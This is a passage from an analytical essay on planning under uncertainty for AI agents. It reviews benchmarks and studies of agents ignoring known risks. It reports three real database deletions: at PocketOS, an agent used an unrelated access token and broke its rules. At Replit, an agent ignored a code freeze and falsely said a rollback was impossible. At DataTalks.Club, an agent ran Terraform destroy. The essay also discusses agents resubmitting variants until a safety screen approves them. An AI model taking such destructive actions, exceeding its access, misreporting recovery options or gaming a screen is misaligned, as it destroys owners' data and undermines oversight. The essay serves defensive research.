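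Failures can also make later attempts less reliable without causing exact repeats. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent whose error rate per step rises after a failed attempt because its transcript now contains incorrect output. If the error rate per step on a ten-step task rises from 1% to 7% after a failure, the first attempt succeeds about 90% of the time and a retry about 48%. Gumaan reports that when Yang fitted this model to results on a coding benchmark, assuming that attempts were independent overestimated the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 percentage points.

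### Finding another way to the goal

If a call can't work, the agent needs a different plan. *Hell or High Water*, a benchmark by Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), tests whether agents can find one. It contains 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question has at least two solutions that use different functions. The agent searches for suitable functions, calls them and reads the results. In one of the two conditions compared, the benchmark disables the first suitable function the agent tries and returns a message saying that the function is unavailable and suggesting another.

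| Model | Correct, all functions working | Correct, first choice disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

A planner with a complete list of the functions and a correct description of each would drop the disabled one and plan again. The language models had to search for the alternative, and they often failed at that step. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in their search results. When Wang and colleagues put just the three relevant functions in Qwen's prompt, disabling one made only a slight difference. The large drops in the table therefore don't show that agents insist on their first plan.

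Another test removed every function that could answer the question, so the right decision was to stop. Llama 3.3 often stopped, but Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. The extra attempts did no harm because the functions only look up data. The benchmark measures whether agents find a backup plan, but it can't measure whether they cause damage while looking for one. The models tested also date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues left out a detailed test of reasoning models because of the cost.

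### When a retry is harmless

Three conditions make a retry harmless, and the agent can check some of them earlier than others.

1. **Repeating the action can't add a second effect.** Liu and colleagues accept two grounds for this. Either the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or there is proof that the original attempt has ended without an effect. The agent can often check the first before it acts, by reading the tool's documentation. It can check the second only after the failure, and only if the service reports the status of the original request. An ordinary search that finds nothing isn't proof.

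2. **The next attempt has a real chance of success.** The agent normally learns this from the error message. A dropped connection may be worth another try, a missing argument calls for a corrected request, and a refused permission means that the agent should stop and tell the user.

3. **The action has no irreversible outcome of its own.** Documentation may warn of one, and the agent can sometimes practise on a copy. Past success is weak evidence if the outcome is rare.

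A key can't protect a request already sent without one, so the agent has to attach it before anything goes wrong. An agent that planned only for the nominal outcome would have no reason to do that. In Li's tests, the most capable models attached a key in 98% of the runs where the service accepted one, without being told to. The instruction to do everything exactly once may have prompted them, or they may have learned the habit from example code, in which case using a key wouldn't show that they had considered the chance of a lost reply.

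## When an agent does lasting damage, had it overlooked the outcome or disregarded it?

An agent that deletes a company's database may never have considered the loss, may have considered it and gone ahead, or may have thought it was deleting something else. The damage is the same in all three cases, but the agent planned the way FF-Replan did only in the first.

### Four explanations for one act

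Suppose an agent is tidying up after a test and is about to delete a storage volume, which is a disk rented from a cloud provider. There is a 2% chance that the volume holds the company's live data. Losing that data counts as 1,000 steps, as in the customer-table example, and looking at the volume first costs one step. A careful agent would calculate

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, L(s')$$

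Here *b(s)* is the probability the agent gives to each possible present state, *T* is the probability of each result of action *a*, and *L* is the loss that comes with that result. If deletion always destroys whatever is on the volume, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1 × 1,000 = 20 steps, so the agent should look first. It might delete the volume anyway for any of four reasons:

1. The bad outcome was missing from its plan. For example, the agent assumed that it could always get a deleted volume back, so *T* left out permanent loss.
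2. The agent knew about the bad outcome but didn't weigh it. If someone had asked, it would have given roughly the right figures, but its choice didn't depend on them.
3. The agent was wrong about the present state. It was certain that the volume held only test data, so *b* was 0 for live data. It may have been right about everything that deletion does.
4. The agent broke an explicit instruction. Someone had told it to delete nothing without asking, so it had no decision left to make.

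Determinization can make a planner miss a possible outcome, but it doesn't give the planner a wrong picture of the present state. A planner that determinizes and knows the volume is live will predict with certainty that deleting it loses the data, and will avoid deletion if its goal includes keeping the data. The two faults are more alike when an agent first puts a 2% chance on the volume being live and then ignores that chance, because ignoring an unlikely state does the same harm as ignoring an unlikely outcome.

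The best way to tell the explanations apart would be to copy the agent's transcript up to just before the deletion, change one thing, and run the agent many times from there.

| Change to the transcript | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the volume holds live data | If it now stops, it was wrong about the state. If it still deletes the volume, it isn't weighing the loss. |
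| Ask it to list the possible results before acting | If the list omits the loss, the agent probably left it out of its plan too. If the list includes the loss and the agent deletes the volume anyway, it isn't weighing the loss. |
| Make the loss much larger or smaller | If the choice never changes, the loss plays no part in it. |
| Remove the instruction not to delete | If the agent behaves the same way, the instruction had no effect. |

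The result would be ambiguous if the agent listed the loss and then stopped, because the question may have brought the loss to its attention. The agent clearly had the information, but the test wouldn't show whether its original plan accounted for the loss.

### Models that can name a risk and still take it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study in simulated situations in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They collected 934 runs in which language-model agents used tools and another language model made up the tools' responses. They kept 328 in which the agent had done something risky and used them to test nine models in three ways.

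In the knowledge test, the model read a short description of the situation and the action and judged whether the action was risky. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. In the identification test, the model judged the full record of the run. In the execution test, it took over just before the risky action and continued the task. A language model scored the resulting actions from 0 to 3 for safety, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

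| Test | Average pass rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 99.3% | 98.5% and 99.7% |
| Identification | 78.2% | 60.4% and 88.4% |
| Execution | 13.3% | 4.9% and 25.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of more than 23% from knowledge to identification, although the average pass rates differ by 21 points. More capable models didn't have a clearly smaller gap between identification and execution, and neither did DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the newest agents may do better.

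The knowledge scores probably overstate what the models know. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The descriptions can also reveal the answer, because the phrase "without verifying their importance" names the agent's mistake. The execution scores probably make agents look worse than they are in ordinary work, since Tang and colleagues chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong.

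The remedy gives better evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge. Tang and colleagues also used the same language model as a verifier, which read each proposed action and, if it found a risk, sent back a critique so that the agent could propose something safer. Another step first rewrote the run as a general description, because the models had done so well on general descriptions. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14.0% to 69.3%, so the share of unsafe runs fell from 86% to 31%, or by nearly two-thirds. The "55.3%" reduction in the abstract is this change measured in percentage points.

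Adding only safety guidelines to the agent's prompt raised the average to 45%, and raised DeepSeek-R1 from 16% to 69%. The models therefore had much of the information they needed, and used more of it when prompted to.

### Choosing a move that the model reports as blocked

An experiment with no random outcomes can show whether agents make bad choices for reasons other than overlooking an unlikely result. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, on a 9×9 grid where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model received a complete map at every step, and every move was deterministic.

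Okcu and colleagues asked the model about the map and trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read its position and progress from its internal activity. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction. They also forced the model to name a move at many points during its reasoning. In 161 instances, its preferred move changed from good to bad, and in 66 of these (41%) all six of its reports about the current state stayed correct. A wrong picture of the map can't easily explain those 66 changes.

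Their main measure is the belief-action gap, the expected value that an agent gives up by not choosing the best action according to its own estimated beliefs. In the storage example, an agent that sees a 2% chance that the volume holds live data expects to lose 20 steps by deleting and 1 by looking, so deleting has a gap of 19. An agent that is certain the volume holds test data has no gap when it deletes the same live data. The measure therefore separates an agent that acts against its own information from one that is misinformed.

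On average, the gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards. At steps where the probes read the state correctly, it fell from 0.51 to 0.29. Reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its estimated beliefs, but didn't close the gap.

These figures are rough, because Okcu and colleagues had to infer how much the model valued each state from the moves it made. Their estimate predicted the model's next move 45% of the time after it reasoned and 29% of the time before, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Walking into a wall also does no damage, so the study can't test whether the model would be more careful if a wrong move destroyed something.

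### Is a determinized planner still a fair comparison?

Once FF-Replan has deleted flat tires from its model, querying the model cannot recover them. The language models that Tang and colleagues tested, however, could usually identify the danger when asked, and a paragraph of guidelines changed the behavior of many of them. This counts against the simplest version of the analogy between the two, in which the agent ignores a bad outcome because its model no longer contains it.

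The analogy can still be defended, because FF-Replan also received a full problem description that listed flat tires, and it stopped consulting that description after determinizing. A language model's general knowledge might be like the full description, and the few considerations it brings to a particular decision might be like the determinized copy. The execution test doesn't rule this out, because it scored only what the agents did, not whether their reasoning had mentioned the danger beforehand.

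Even so, the two faults call for different repairs. If an agent's model leaves out an outcome, the agent needs more data or a better model. If the agent can already name the outcome, it needs something that makes it use that knowledge before it acts. Tang and colleagues say the cause of the gap is unclear, but they suggest that safety training happens mostly in conversations and may carry over poorly to acting with tools.

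### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday, 24 April 2026, the date that Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives, an AI agent deleted its production database, meaning the live one its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, told the story the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

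1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It found that some credentials didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realizing that it gave full access to the account.
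4. It sent a single deletion request. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and its recent backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The last step had its usual result, since Railway's documentation stated that this request permanently deletes a volume and all its data. A planner that expected only the usual result would have predicted the loss, provided it knew what was on the volume.

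The best explanation is that the agent was mistaken about the present state. Deleting the production database wouldn't have fixed a problem in staging, so the agent probably took the volume for a staging one. Even so, it deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete, without checking the contents or making a copy. It either overlooked the chance that it had the wrong volume or gave that chance too little weight.

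The agent also broke instructions, though less plainly than the headlines suggested. Its rules were never to guess and not to run destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so the second rule didn't literally cover it, but anyone reading it would have understood its purpose.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This agrees with the most likely explanation, but it's weak evidence for it because the agent wrote the message after the event, in reply to someone who had just lost his data. Another model that read the same transcript could probably have written much the same confession.

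Okcu and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution. When the model clearly stated its decision in its reasoning, its preferred move had nearly always settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the reasoning a model writes before acting can lag behind its choice, an explanation written afterwards is a poor guide to that choice. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advised caution about details that came from the chatbot. The confession is more useful where someone can check its claims. For example, the agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, which a log of its actions would confirm or refute.

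### Irreversible for whom?

At first, the loss looked permanent. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted him, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

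Railway had kept offsite backups for disasters such as hardware failure. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the old deletion request also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. In TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, a Railway spokesperson attributes much of the delay to a support engineer who thought someone was already handling the case.

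Neither the agent nor Crane could undo the deletion, but Railway could in half an hour. Whether the deletion was reversible therefore depends on whether repairs by someone other than the agent count. Restoring the data also didn't undo the disruption on Saturday, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them.

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the same request to delete one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread ends without a recovery. The employee may not have known about the disaster backups, or the backups may not have covered that volume.

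After the PocketOS recovery, another customer, docrocket-mad, asked Railway for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. This customer had lost data through a command inside the database, which left the volume intact. The accepted answer was that Railway couldn't reverse individual database commands unless the customer had made backups.

An agent about to delete something usually can't know whether the provider keeps a hidden copy or whether an employee will look for one. It should therefore treat the deletion as irreversible unless it can confirm that it can undo it.

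### The Replit deletion

Replit is a service whose agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry records that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system, and that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. SFist (2025) describes screenshots Lemkin posted in which the agent wrote that it had ignored a directive to show all proposed changes before making them.

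The best-supported explanation here is that the agent broke its instructions, because Lemkin's instructions covered exactly what it did. That doesn't explain why it broke them. In a long session, early instructions can drop out of a language model's context window, so the agent may no longer have had them. If it did still have them, it acted against them. A full transcript would help to distinguish these cases.

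The agent may also have been wrong about the present state, mistaking the production database for disposable development data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent was working in development when it deleted production data, and Replit then started separating development and production databases automatically. Such a mistake could explain the deletion, but the public accounts don't establish that the agent made it.

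After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version. He tried the rollback, and it worked. LatestLY reproduces his post saying that Replit "was wrong", and Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. The agent wrongly predicted failure, which is the opposite of expecting success too often. If Lemkin had relied on that prediction, he would have treated a repairable loss as permanent.

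According to Tom's Hardware, the agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking". People often say this about their own mistakes, so a language model could easily write it whatever had caused the deletion. The agent had also been wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin was able to check, so there's little reason to trust its account of a panic that nobody can test.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

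Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, described a third deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description and keeps a record of the resources it manages.

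According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev wanted to clean up duplicates, but the agent erased the production system, including a database with years of course data. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, describes a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions that ended with the agent running Terraform's "destroy" command. Here too, the customer needed the cloud provider to recover the data, and Amazon's support staff helped him get it back within about a day.

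This accident gives the clearest evidence of an agent being mistaken about the present state of the system. The explanation comes from the owner, not from the agent, and it identifies a physical cause that anyone with the laptop could check. The Terraform command also worked normally, and it would have removed only what Grigorev wanted to remove if the agent had been right about the system.

The accounts mention no instruction that the agent broke. Grigorev had given it more responsibility than usual. A commenter in dsr12's Hacker News thread (2026) about the article quotes him as writing that he "let Claude Code run terraform plan and then terraform apply" without going through the plan himself. The "plan" command lists what Terraform will create, change or delete, and "apply" carries it out. Because the list names the resources about to be deleted, reading it can correct a wrong picture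 of the system without any estimate of probabilities.

| Explanation | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome missing from the plan | Possible, but the deletion had its normal result | Possible, with no direct evidence | Possible, but the command had its normal result |
| Outcome known but not weighed | Possible: the agent deleted the volume without a check or a copy | Possible, with no direct evidence | Possible, with no direct evidence |
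| Wrong about the present state | Most likely | Possible: the live database wasn't separate from development | Best supported |
| Broke an instruction | Partly: a rule against guessing, and a narrower rule about git | Best supported | None reported |

These accidents are a poor sample for judging how often agents overlook rare outcomes. An agent that deletes a whole database against its owner's wishes makes the news. If an agent converts a table without a backup and hits the one conversion in 200 that destroys the data, the owner may blame a software bug or bad luck and never ask why there was no backup. Accidents caused by planning on the nominal outcome could therefore be common without appearing in reports like these.

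## Which methods for avoiding dead ends carry over?

After FF-Replan's success, researchers looked for planners that kept most of its speed but avoided more dead ends. Four of their ideas might help other agents: changing the planner's objective, choosing more carefully which outcomes to keep, preparing for unexpected outcomes before acting, and looking ahead at what a replanner would do. Each idea needs information that the planning competitions provided, such as a list of outcomes or their probabilities. An agent that works with real tools has to get that information some other way.

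### Changing the objective

As in the Everest example, a planner can aim for the highest chance of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, call the first part of this objective MaxProb. A goal state has the value 1, a dead end has the value 0, and every other state has the value of its best action:

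$$P^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, P^*(s')$$

Converting the customer table in place reaches the goal with probability 0.995. Copying the table first reaches it with probability 1, so a MaxProb planner makes the copy, and nobody has to set a penalty, measured in steps, for losing the table.

The drawback is that the planner will accept any number of extra steps for any gain in the probability of success, however small. It would still make the copy if that took 10,000 steps, and it would make a second copy to guard against a one-in-a-billion fault in the first. Steinmetz and colleagues also consider a weaker objective, which requires only that the chance of success reach a threshold. Converting in place meets a threshold of 0.99 but not one of 0.999. Because the risks add up across tables, a threshold that seems strict for one table can be lax for a hundred.

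A finite penalty for dead ends makes the tradeoff explicit. In their experiments, Pineda and Zilberstein cap the cost of every state at a number *D*, which they set to 500:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{D,\ \min_a \Big[C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]\Big\}$$

With *D* at 500 steps, the planner makes the backup, since the break-even point is about 197 steps. But the cap also gives a state 600 steps from the goal the same value as a dead end.

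MaxProb has a different technical problem. If the planner starts by giving the value 1 to every state it doesn't know is a dead end, an action that leads back to the same state keeps that value however often the planner updates it, so going in circles looks like certain success. Steinmetz and colleagues discuss a method for removing such loops. They also study planning with a limited budget, where the problem disappears because every action uses some of the budget. A language-model agent with a limit on its tool calls already has such a budget.

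Stating the new objective is easier than getting an agent to act on it. If a learned-model agent gets a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise, its value estimates will estimate its chance of success, but they will be too high if its data contains no failures. For a language-model agent, the objective can go in the prompt. Gross and colleagues did that on the slippery lake, and most of their models still fell in. Telling an agent to prefer the safer action helps little if it can't work out which action that is.

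The new objective also protects only what the goal includes. When the rare outcome erases only the consent column, plans with and without a backup score equally under MaxProb, and the agent skips the backup. A penalty for dead ends never applies in this case. Adding "the consent column is intact" to the goal lowers the chance of success in place to 0.995, and MaxProb again favors the backup, provided that the agent checks the column before it discards the copy.

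### Choosing which outcomes to keep

FF-Replan kept either the most likely outcome or all of them. Pineda and Zilberstein showed that a planner can learn which outcomes to keep:

1. Take the smallest problem of a given kind and list every way of keeping one outcome per action.
2. For each version, run a replanner many times in a simulation with the true probabilities. Record how often it reaches the goal and at what cost.
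3. Choose the version with the highest success rate, and use cost to break ties.
4. Plan with that version on the larger problems.

They tried this partly because of a puzzle called triangle tireworld, which resembles the 2004 tire problem but has no roadside help. The car may get a flat tire on any move, and only some locations have spares. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) explain in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* that only one path has a spare at every location. A planner that assumes the tires stay intact has no reason to take that path, but one that assumes a flat after every move has to, because every other path leaves the car stranded. The table shows how many of 50 trials reached the goal.

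| Outcome the planner keeps | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problems 4 to 9 | Problem 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tire goes flat | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 each | 28 |
| The tire stays intact | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0 each | 0 |

The planner that expected flat tires fell short on problem 10 only because it ran out of time. (The 2019 paper gives the probability of a flat tire in this test as 60% in one sentence and implies 40% in another, so it's unclear which outcome was more likely.) The pessimistic plan works because any unexpected outcome, such as the tire surviving a move, lets the car replan from a better position than it expected.

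Always keeping the worst outcome would be a bad rule, however. In an air-travel domain where the agent can try again after a failure, as in ztravel, the learning procedure kept the successful outcome of every action, even one that works only one time in 25, and the planner then solved every trial. Pineda and Zilberstein expect worst-case planning to do badly on a simulated racetrack where the car sometimes slips.

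Sometimes modeling one outcome per action is not enough, whichever outcome is chosen. On three racetracks, the best possible single-outcome model produced plans that were 9%, 28% and 49% worse than the optimum. Keeping up to two outcomes per action reduced these gaps to 5%, 7% and 12%.

The customer table is another such case, since a planner that assumes every conversion destroys the table finds no plan. The model can instead keep two results, "converted" and "destroyed", without probabilities, and the planner can be required to have a way of reaching the goal after either. Converting in place doesn't meet this requirement because the agent can't recover the table once it is destroyed, but copying the table first does, because the agent can restore the copy and try again. The planner therefore chooses to make the copy without knowing whether the loss happens one time in 200 or one time in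 two.

*From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning*, by Camacho, Muise and McIlraith, introduces a planner called ProbPRP. It finds a plan that could reach the goal, then plans for the other outcomes of each action. If it recognizes that an outcome leads to a dead end, it bans the action in that situation and starts again. If every dead end in the problem is avoidable, the finished plan is certain to reach the goal. ProbPRP uses probabilities only to favor plans that are likely to be short.

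This idea suits a language-model agent well, because the models that Tang and colleagues tested could usually identify a danger when asked. Before each change, the agent could write down one serious way the change might go wrong and the command it would run next if that happened. If it has no such command, it needs a different first step. The model may still name the wrong danger, but the check can make its vague knowledge of risk specific enough to change the plan.

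This is harder for a learned-model agent, because its network produces numbers instead of named results and the outcomes it can represent come from its data. A designer could add an accident by hand, for example by making the model sometimes generate a state in which the motor has failed. Learning which outcomes to keep is harder still for both kinds of agent. The agent needs somewhere it can fail without doing harm, and often enough to see the rare result. On a copy of the customer table, that would take hundreds of trial conversions.

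### Preparing for surprises before acting

RFF, the 2008 winner, keeps planning until it is unlikely to need a new plan. Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, in *RFF*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Keep the most likely outcome of each action and ask FF for a plan.
2. Go back to the original problem and find every state that the plan's actions could lead to but that the plan doesn't cover.
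3. Ask FF for a new plan from each of these states and add it to the policy. To save time, RFF can aim for a state that the policy already covers instead of the final goal.
4. Simulate many runs from the start and count how many end in an uncovered state. Stop if the share is below a threshold, and otherwise return to step 2.

The threshold limits the chance of having to replan, which Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues explicitly distinguish from the chance of missing the goal. In the customer table example, RFF's first plan is to convert in place. A harmless failure leaves the agent in the starting state, which the plan covers. RFF therefore has to replan only if the table is destroyed, which has a total probability of about 0.5%. Later comparisons with other planners set the threshold at 20%. With that threshold, or even one of 1%, RFF would stop planning at once and run the conversion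 without a backup.

With a threshold of 0.1%, RFF would look for a plan from the destroyed table, where none exists. Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues say their planner doesn't currently handle dead ends. It has no step that goes back to the first action to check whether a copy would have helped.

RFF also inherits the weakness of its first step, which plans on the most likely outcome. Camacho and colleagues tested it on triangle tireworld with a 50% chance of a flat tire, where the choice of outcome is arbitrary, and RFF solved those problems. When they lowered the chance to 45%, or kept it at 50% and changed the order in which the problem file listed the outcomes, RFF's success rate fell to 1% or less on problems 4 to 10. ProbPRP still found safe plans, because it plans to survive a flat tire whether the chance is 45% or 50%.

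Preparing for surprises is still useful where stopping to think is dangerous or slow. The robot that may slide off the sidewalk benefits from knowing its next move before it lands in traffic. A language-model agent can prepare by writing a script with a branch for a timeout, but it would have to estimate each branch's probability itself. The threshold has no direct equivalent for a learned-model agent with a trained policy, since the policy gives an action for every state. The closest substitute would be the chance of reaching a state unlike anything in the training data, where the policy's action is unreliable.

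### Looking ahead over the replanner

Policy rollout uses a weak planner to judge actions instead of choosing them. For each action available now, the agent simulates taking it and then letting the replanner finish the job. It does this many times, averages the results and takes the action with the best average. If π is the replanner and V^π is the average cost of leaving the rest to it, the agent chooses

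$$\arg\min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \Big]$$

This works well on the customer table, even though FF-Replan never makes a copy. If a copy exists when the table is destroyed, FF-Replan's new plan is to restore it. Simulations that begin by making a copy average 2.04 steps, while those that begin with the conversion average 6.15 if a loss counts as 1,000 steps, so the agent makes the copy.

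Like any planner that samples outcomes, the agent may still simulate too few conversions to encounter the rare loss, in which case it converts in place. If the agent knows the probabilities of the first action's outcomes, it can weight each one by its probability and simulate only what follows.

One step of look-ahead also misses precautions that take two steps. Suppose the agent must free disk space before it can make the copy. After freeing the space, FF-Replan would convert in place without making the copy, so freeing space looks like a wasted step in the simulations.

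Pineda and Zilberstein tested a related method that looks further ahead. Their planner, FF-LAO*, uses the true probabilities until a set number of unlikely outcomes has occurred, then assumes that no more will happen and uses FF to finish the plan. SSiPP, another planner in their comparison, solves the problem exactly for the next few steps. The table shows results from 50 trials on each of ten exploding-blocks problems from 2008.

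| Planner | Trials solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| FF-Replan, most likely outcome | 187 |
| RFF | 187 |
| FF-Replan, all outcomes | 200 |
| FF-LAO*, allowing for one unlikely outcome | 214 |
| SSiPP | 250 |
| FF-LAO*, allowing for three unlikely outcomes | 252 |

The gain came from the look-ahead. Without it, FF-LAO* relied only on its learned choice of outcomes and succeeded on just three of the ten problems. RFF did no better than FF-Replan.

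Looking ahead to unlikely outcomes doesn't have to take much computing time. On a larger racetrack with three different finish lines, planning on the most likely outcome alone gave results 19–35% worse than the optimum. Allowing for a single unlikely outcome narrowed the gap to 2–4%, and solving the full problem took 54 to 293 times as much computing time as this method.

All of this requires a simulator that includes the bad outcomes. Learned-model agents have one, but it has gaps where their data does. PlanU doesn't need one because it acts in an environment it can restart. An agent connected to a company's live systems usually has no such environment, so it needs something that predicts results.

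### World models as screens for actions

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text world models, which predict the result of a proposed action from a description of the current situation. The result might be a web page, the output of a command or a user's reply. Some of these models are language models prompted or further trained for the task, and others are programs written by a language model. An agent can try an action in such a model first and act only if the predicted result is good.

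Under the survey's definition, the model returns one next state, which is a nominal outcome unless someone asks the model to describe several possibilities. Programs have the same limitation, but more strictly. Li and colleagues value them because they produce the same result every time, but a program that imitates a payment service will never lose a confirmation unless its author programmed it to.

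In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for agents that operate websites and desktop software, citing irreversible actions as one reason to simulate before acting. At each step, a language model proposes one or more actions. The world model uses relevant tutorials to simulate several steps after each action, then ranks the simulated futures against one another. The agent takes the action with the best future. The relative improvement over other methods was up to 23.4% on a subset of OSWorld (desktop tasks) and up to 16.3% on a subset of WebArena (web tasks).

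Mei and colleagues also tested how well three language models predict results without help. Given an action and two possible next screens, the models picked the right one 77% to 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they had to write a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the reference, compared with 85% to 95% when they had tutorials.

The tutorials might help with some irreversible outcomes. Retrieving Railway's documentation before the PocketOS deletion would have given a system the warning. But most tutorials describe what normally happens and seldom mention the one conversion in 200 that destroys the table.

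R-WoM also ranks actions without rejecting any, so it always carries out the best-ranked one, even if every option is bad. To save computing time, it lets the language model propose a single action when the model is confident, and that action is chosen automatically. The agent would therefore carry out a confident mistake, such as deleting a volume that it is wrongly sure belongs to a test. To screen out bad actions, a method needs a standard that an action can fail on its own, and something for the agent to do when it fails, such as asking a person.

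### When the screen is too optimistic

A screen that predicts success too often will approve actions it should stop. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe an agent that tries to open a door and predicts that the door is now open. If the agent doesn't check, it plans a route through the door, and it may still rely on that prediction after the attempt fails. A screen that starts from the same prediction will approve each attempt.

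Their remedy, Hybrid-WM, adds a small network trained on real results. For each possible action, the network predicts the next state and estimates separately whether the action is valid and how risky it is. The system then compares the changes that the language model expects with the changes that the network expects:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of changes that both predict}}{\text{number of changes that either predicts}}$$

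Suppose the language model predicts that a command will convert a table, and the network predicts that it will convert the table and delete the old backups. The predictions share one of two changes, so agreement is 0.5. Low agreement makes the agent revise its prediction or its action, and moderate agreement raises the estimated risk. The comparison can't catch a mistake that both models make. If neither predicts the loss of the backups, agreement is 1 and only the separate risk estimate can stop the command.

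Song and Cai report a success rate of 83.8% for Hybrid-WM, against 66.8% for an agent that only replans and 76.6% for the best of the other combined methods. These figures come from a simulation of agent behavior that they adjusted to match real runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The simulation also determines how the agent responds to corrections, so the gain might be smaller with a live model that ignores some of them.

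Even a fairly accurate screen can fail if the agent keeps trying to get past it. Suppose a screen wrongly approves 20% of dangerous actions, and the agent answers each rejection with a slight variation on the same action. If the screen's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

A limit on resubmissions keeps an agent from retrying an action until the screen lets it through. It doesn't help when the screen always makes the same mistake about a particular danger, because the first attempt gets through. Preventing that requires information the screen doesn't already have, such as the actual contents of the volume.

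Accurate wording doesn't guarantee a useful screen either. Li and colleagues discuss research showing that a predicted web page can closely match the real one but omit the detail the agent's decision depends on, such as the product it is looking for. In a screen, the missing detail could be that a production database is among the items to delete. The survey also describes agents that turn past failures into rules for later use, which works well when the agent can recover from the first failure.

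### Unlisted outcomes, unknown probabilities and too much caution

An agent can follow the rule that every outcome needs a continuation without listing every cause of failure. It only needs to sort results by what it would do next. A software bug, a full disk and a mistyped table name can all end with a destroyed table, and the agent can respond to all three by restoring a copy. This partly answers the objection that nobody can list an action's possible outcomes outside a planning competition, since a command on a company's server, unlike a tire that either goes flat or doesn't, can fail in ways its authors never imagined. The objection still holds for damage to things the agent doesn't know exist, because nobody will think of preparing a response.

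Exact probabilities rarely matter when a precaution takes few steps and the loss is large, which partly answers another objection, that the probabilities are unknown. An agent could underestimate the risk by a factor of five and still choose the backup if the customer table is worth 1,000 steps, or by a factor of about 5,000 if it is worth a million. ProbPRP avoids dead ends without using the probabilities. They matter more in close decisions, such as choosing between two risky routes when no safe one exists, where a poor estimate can lead to the wrong choice.

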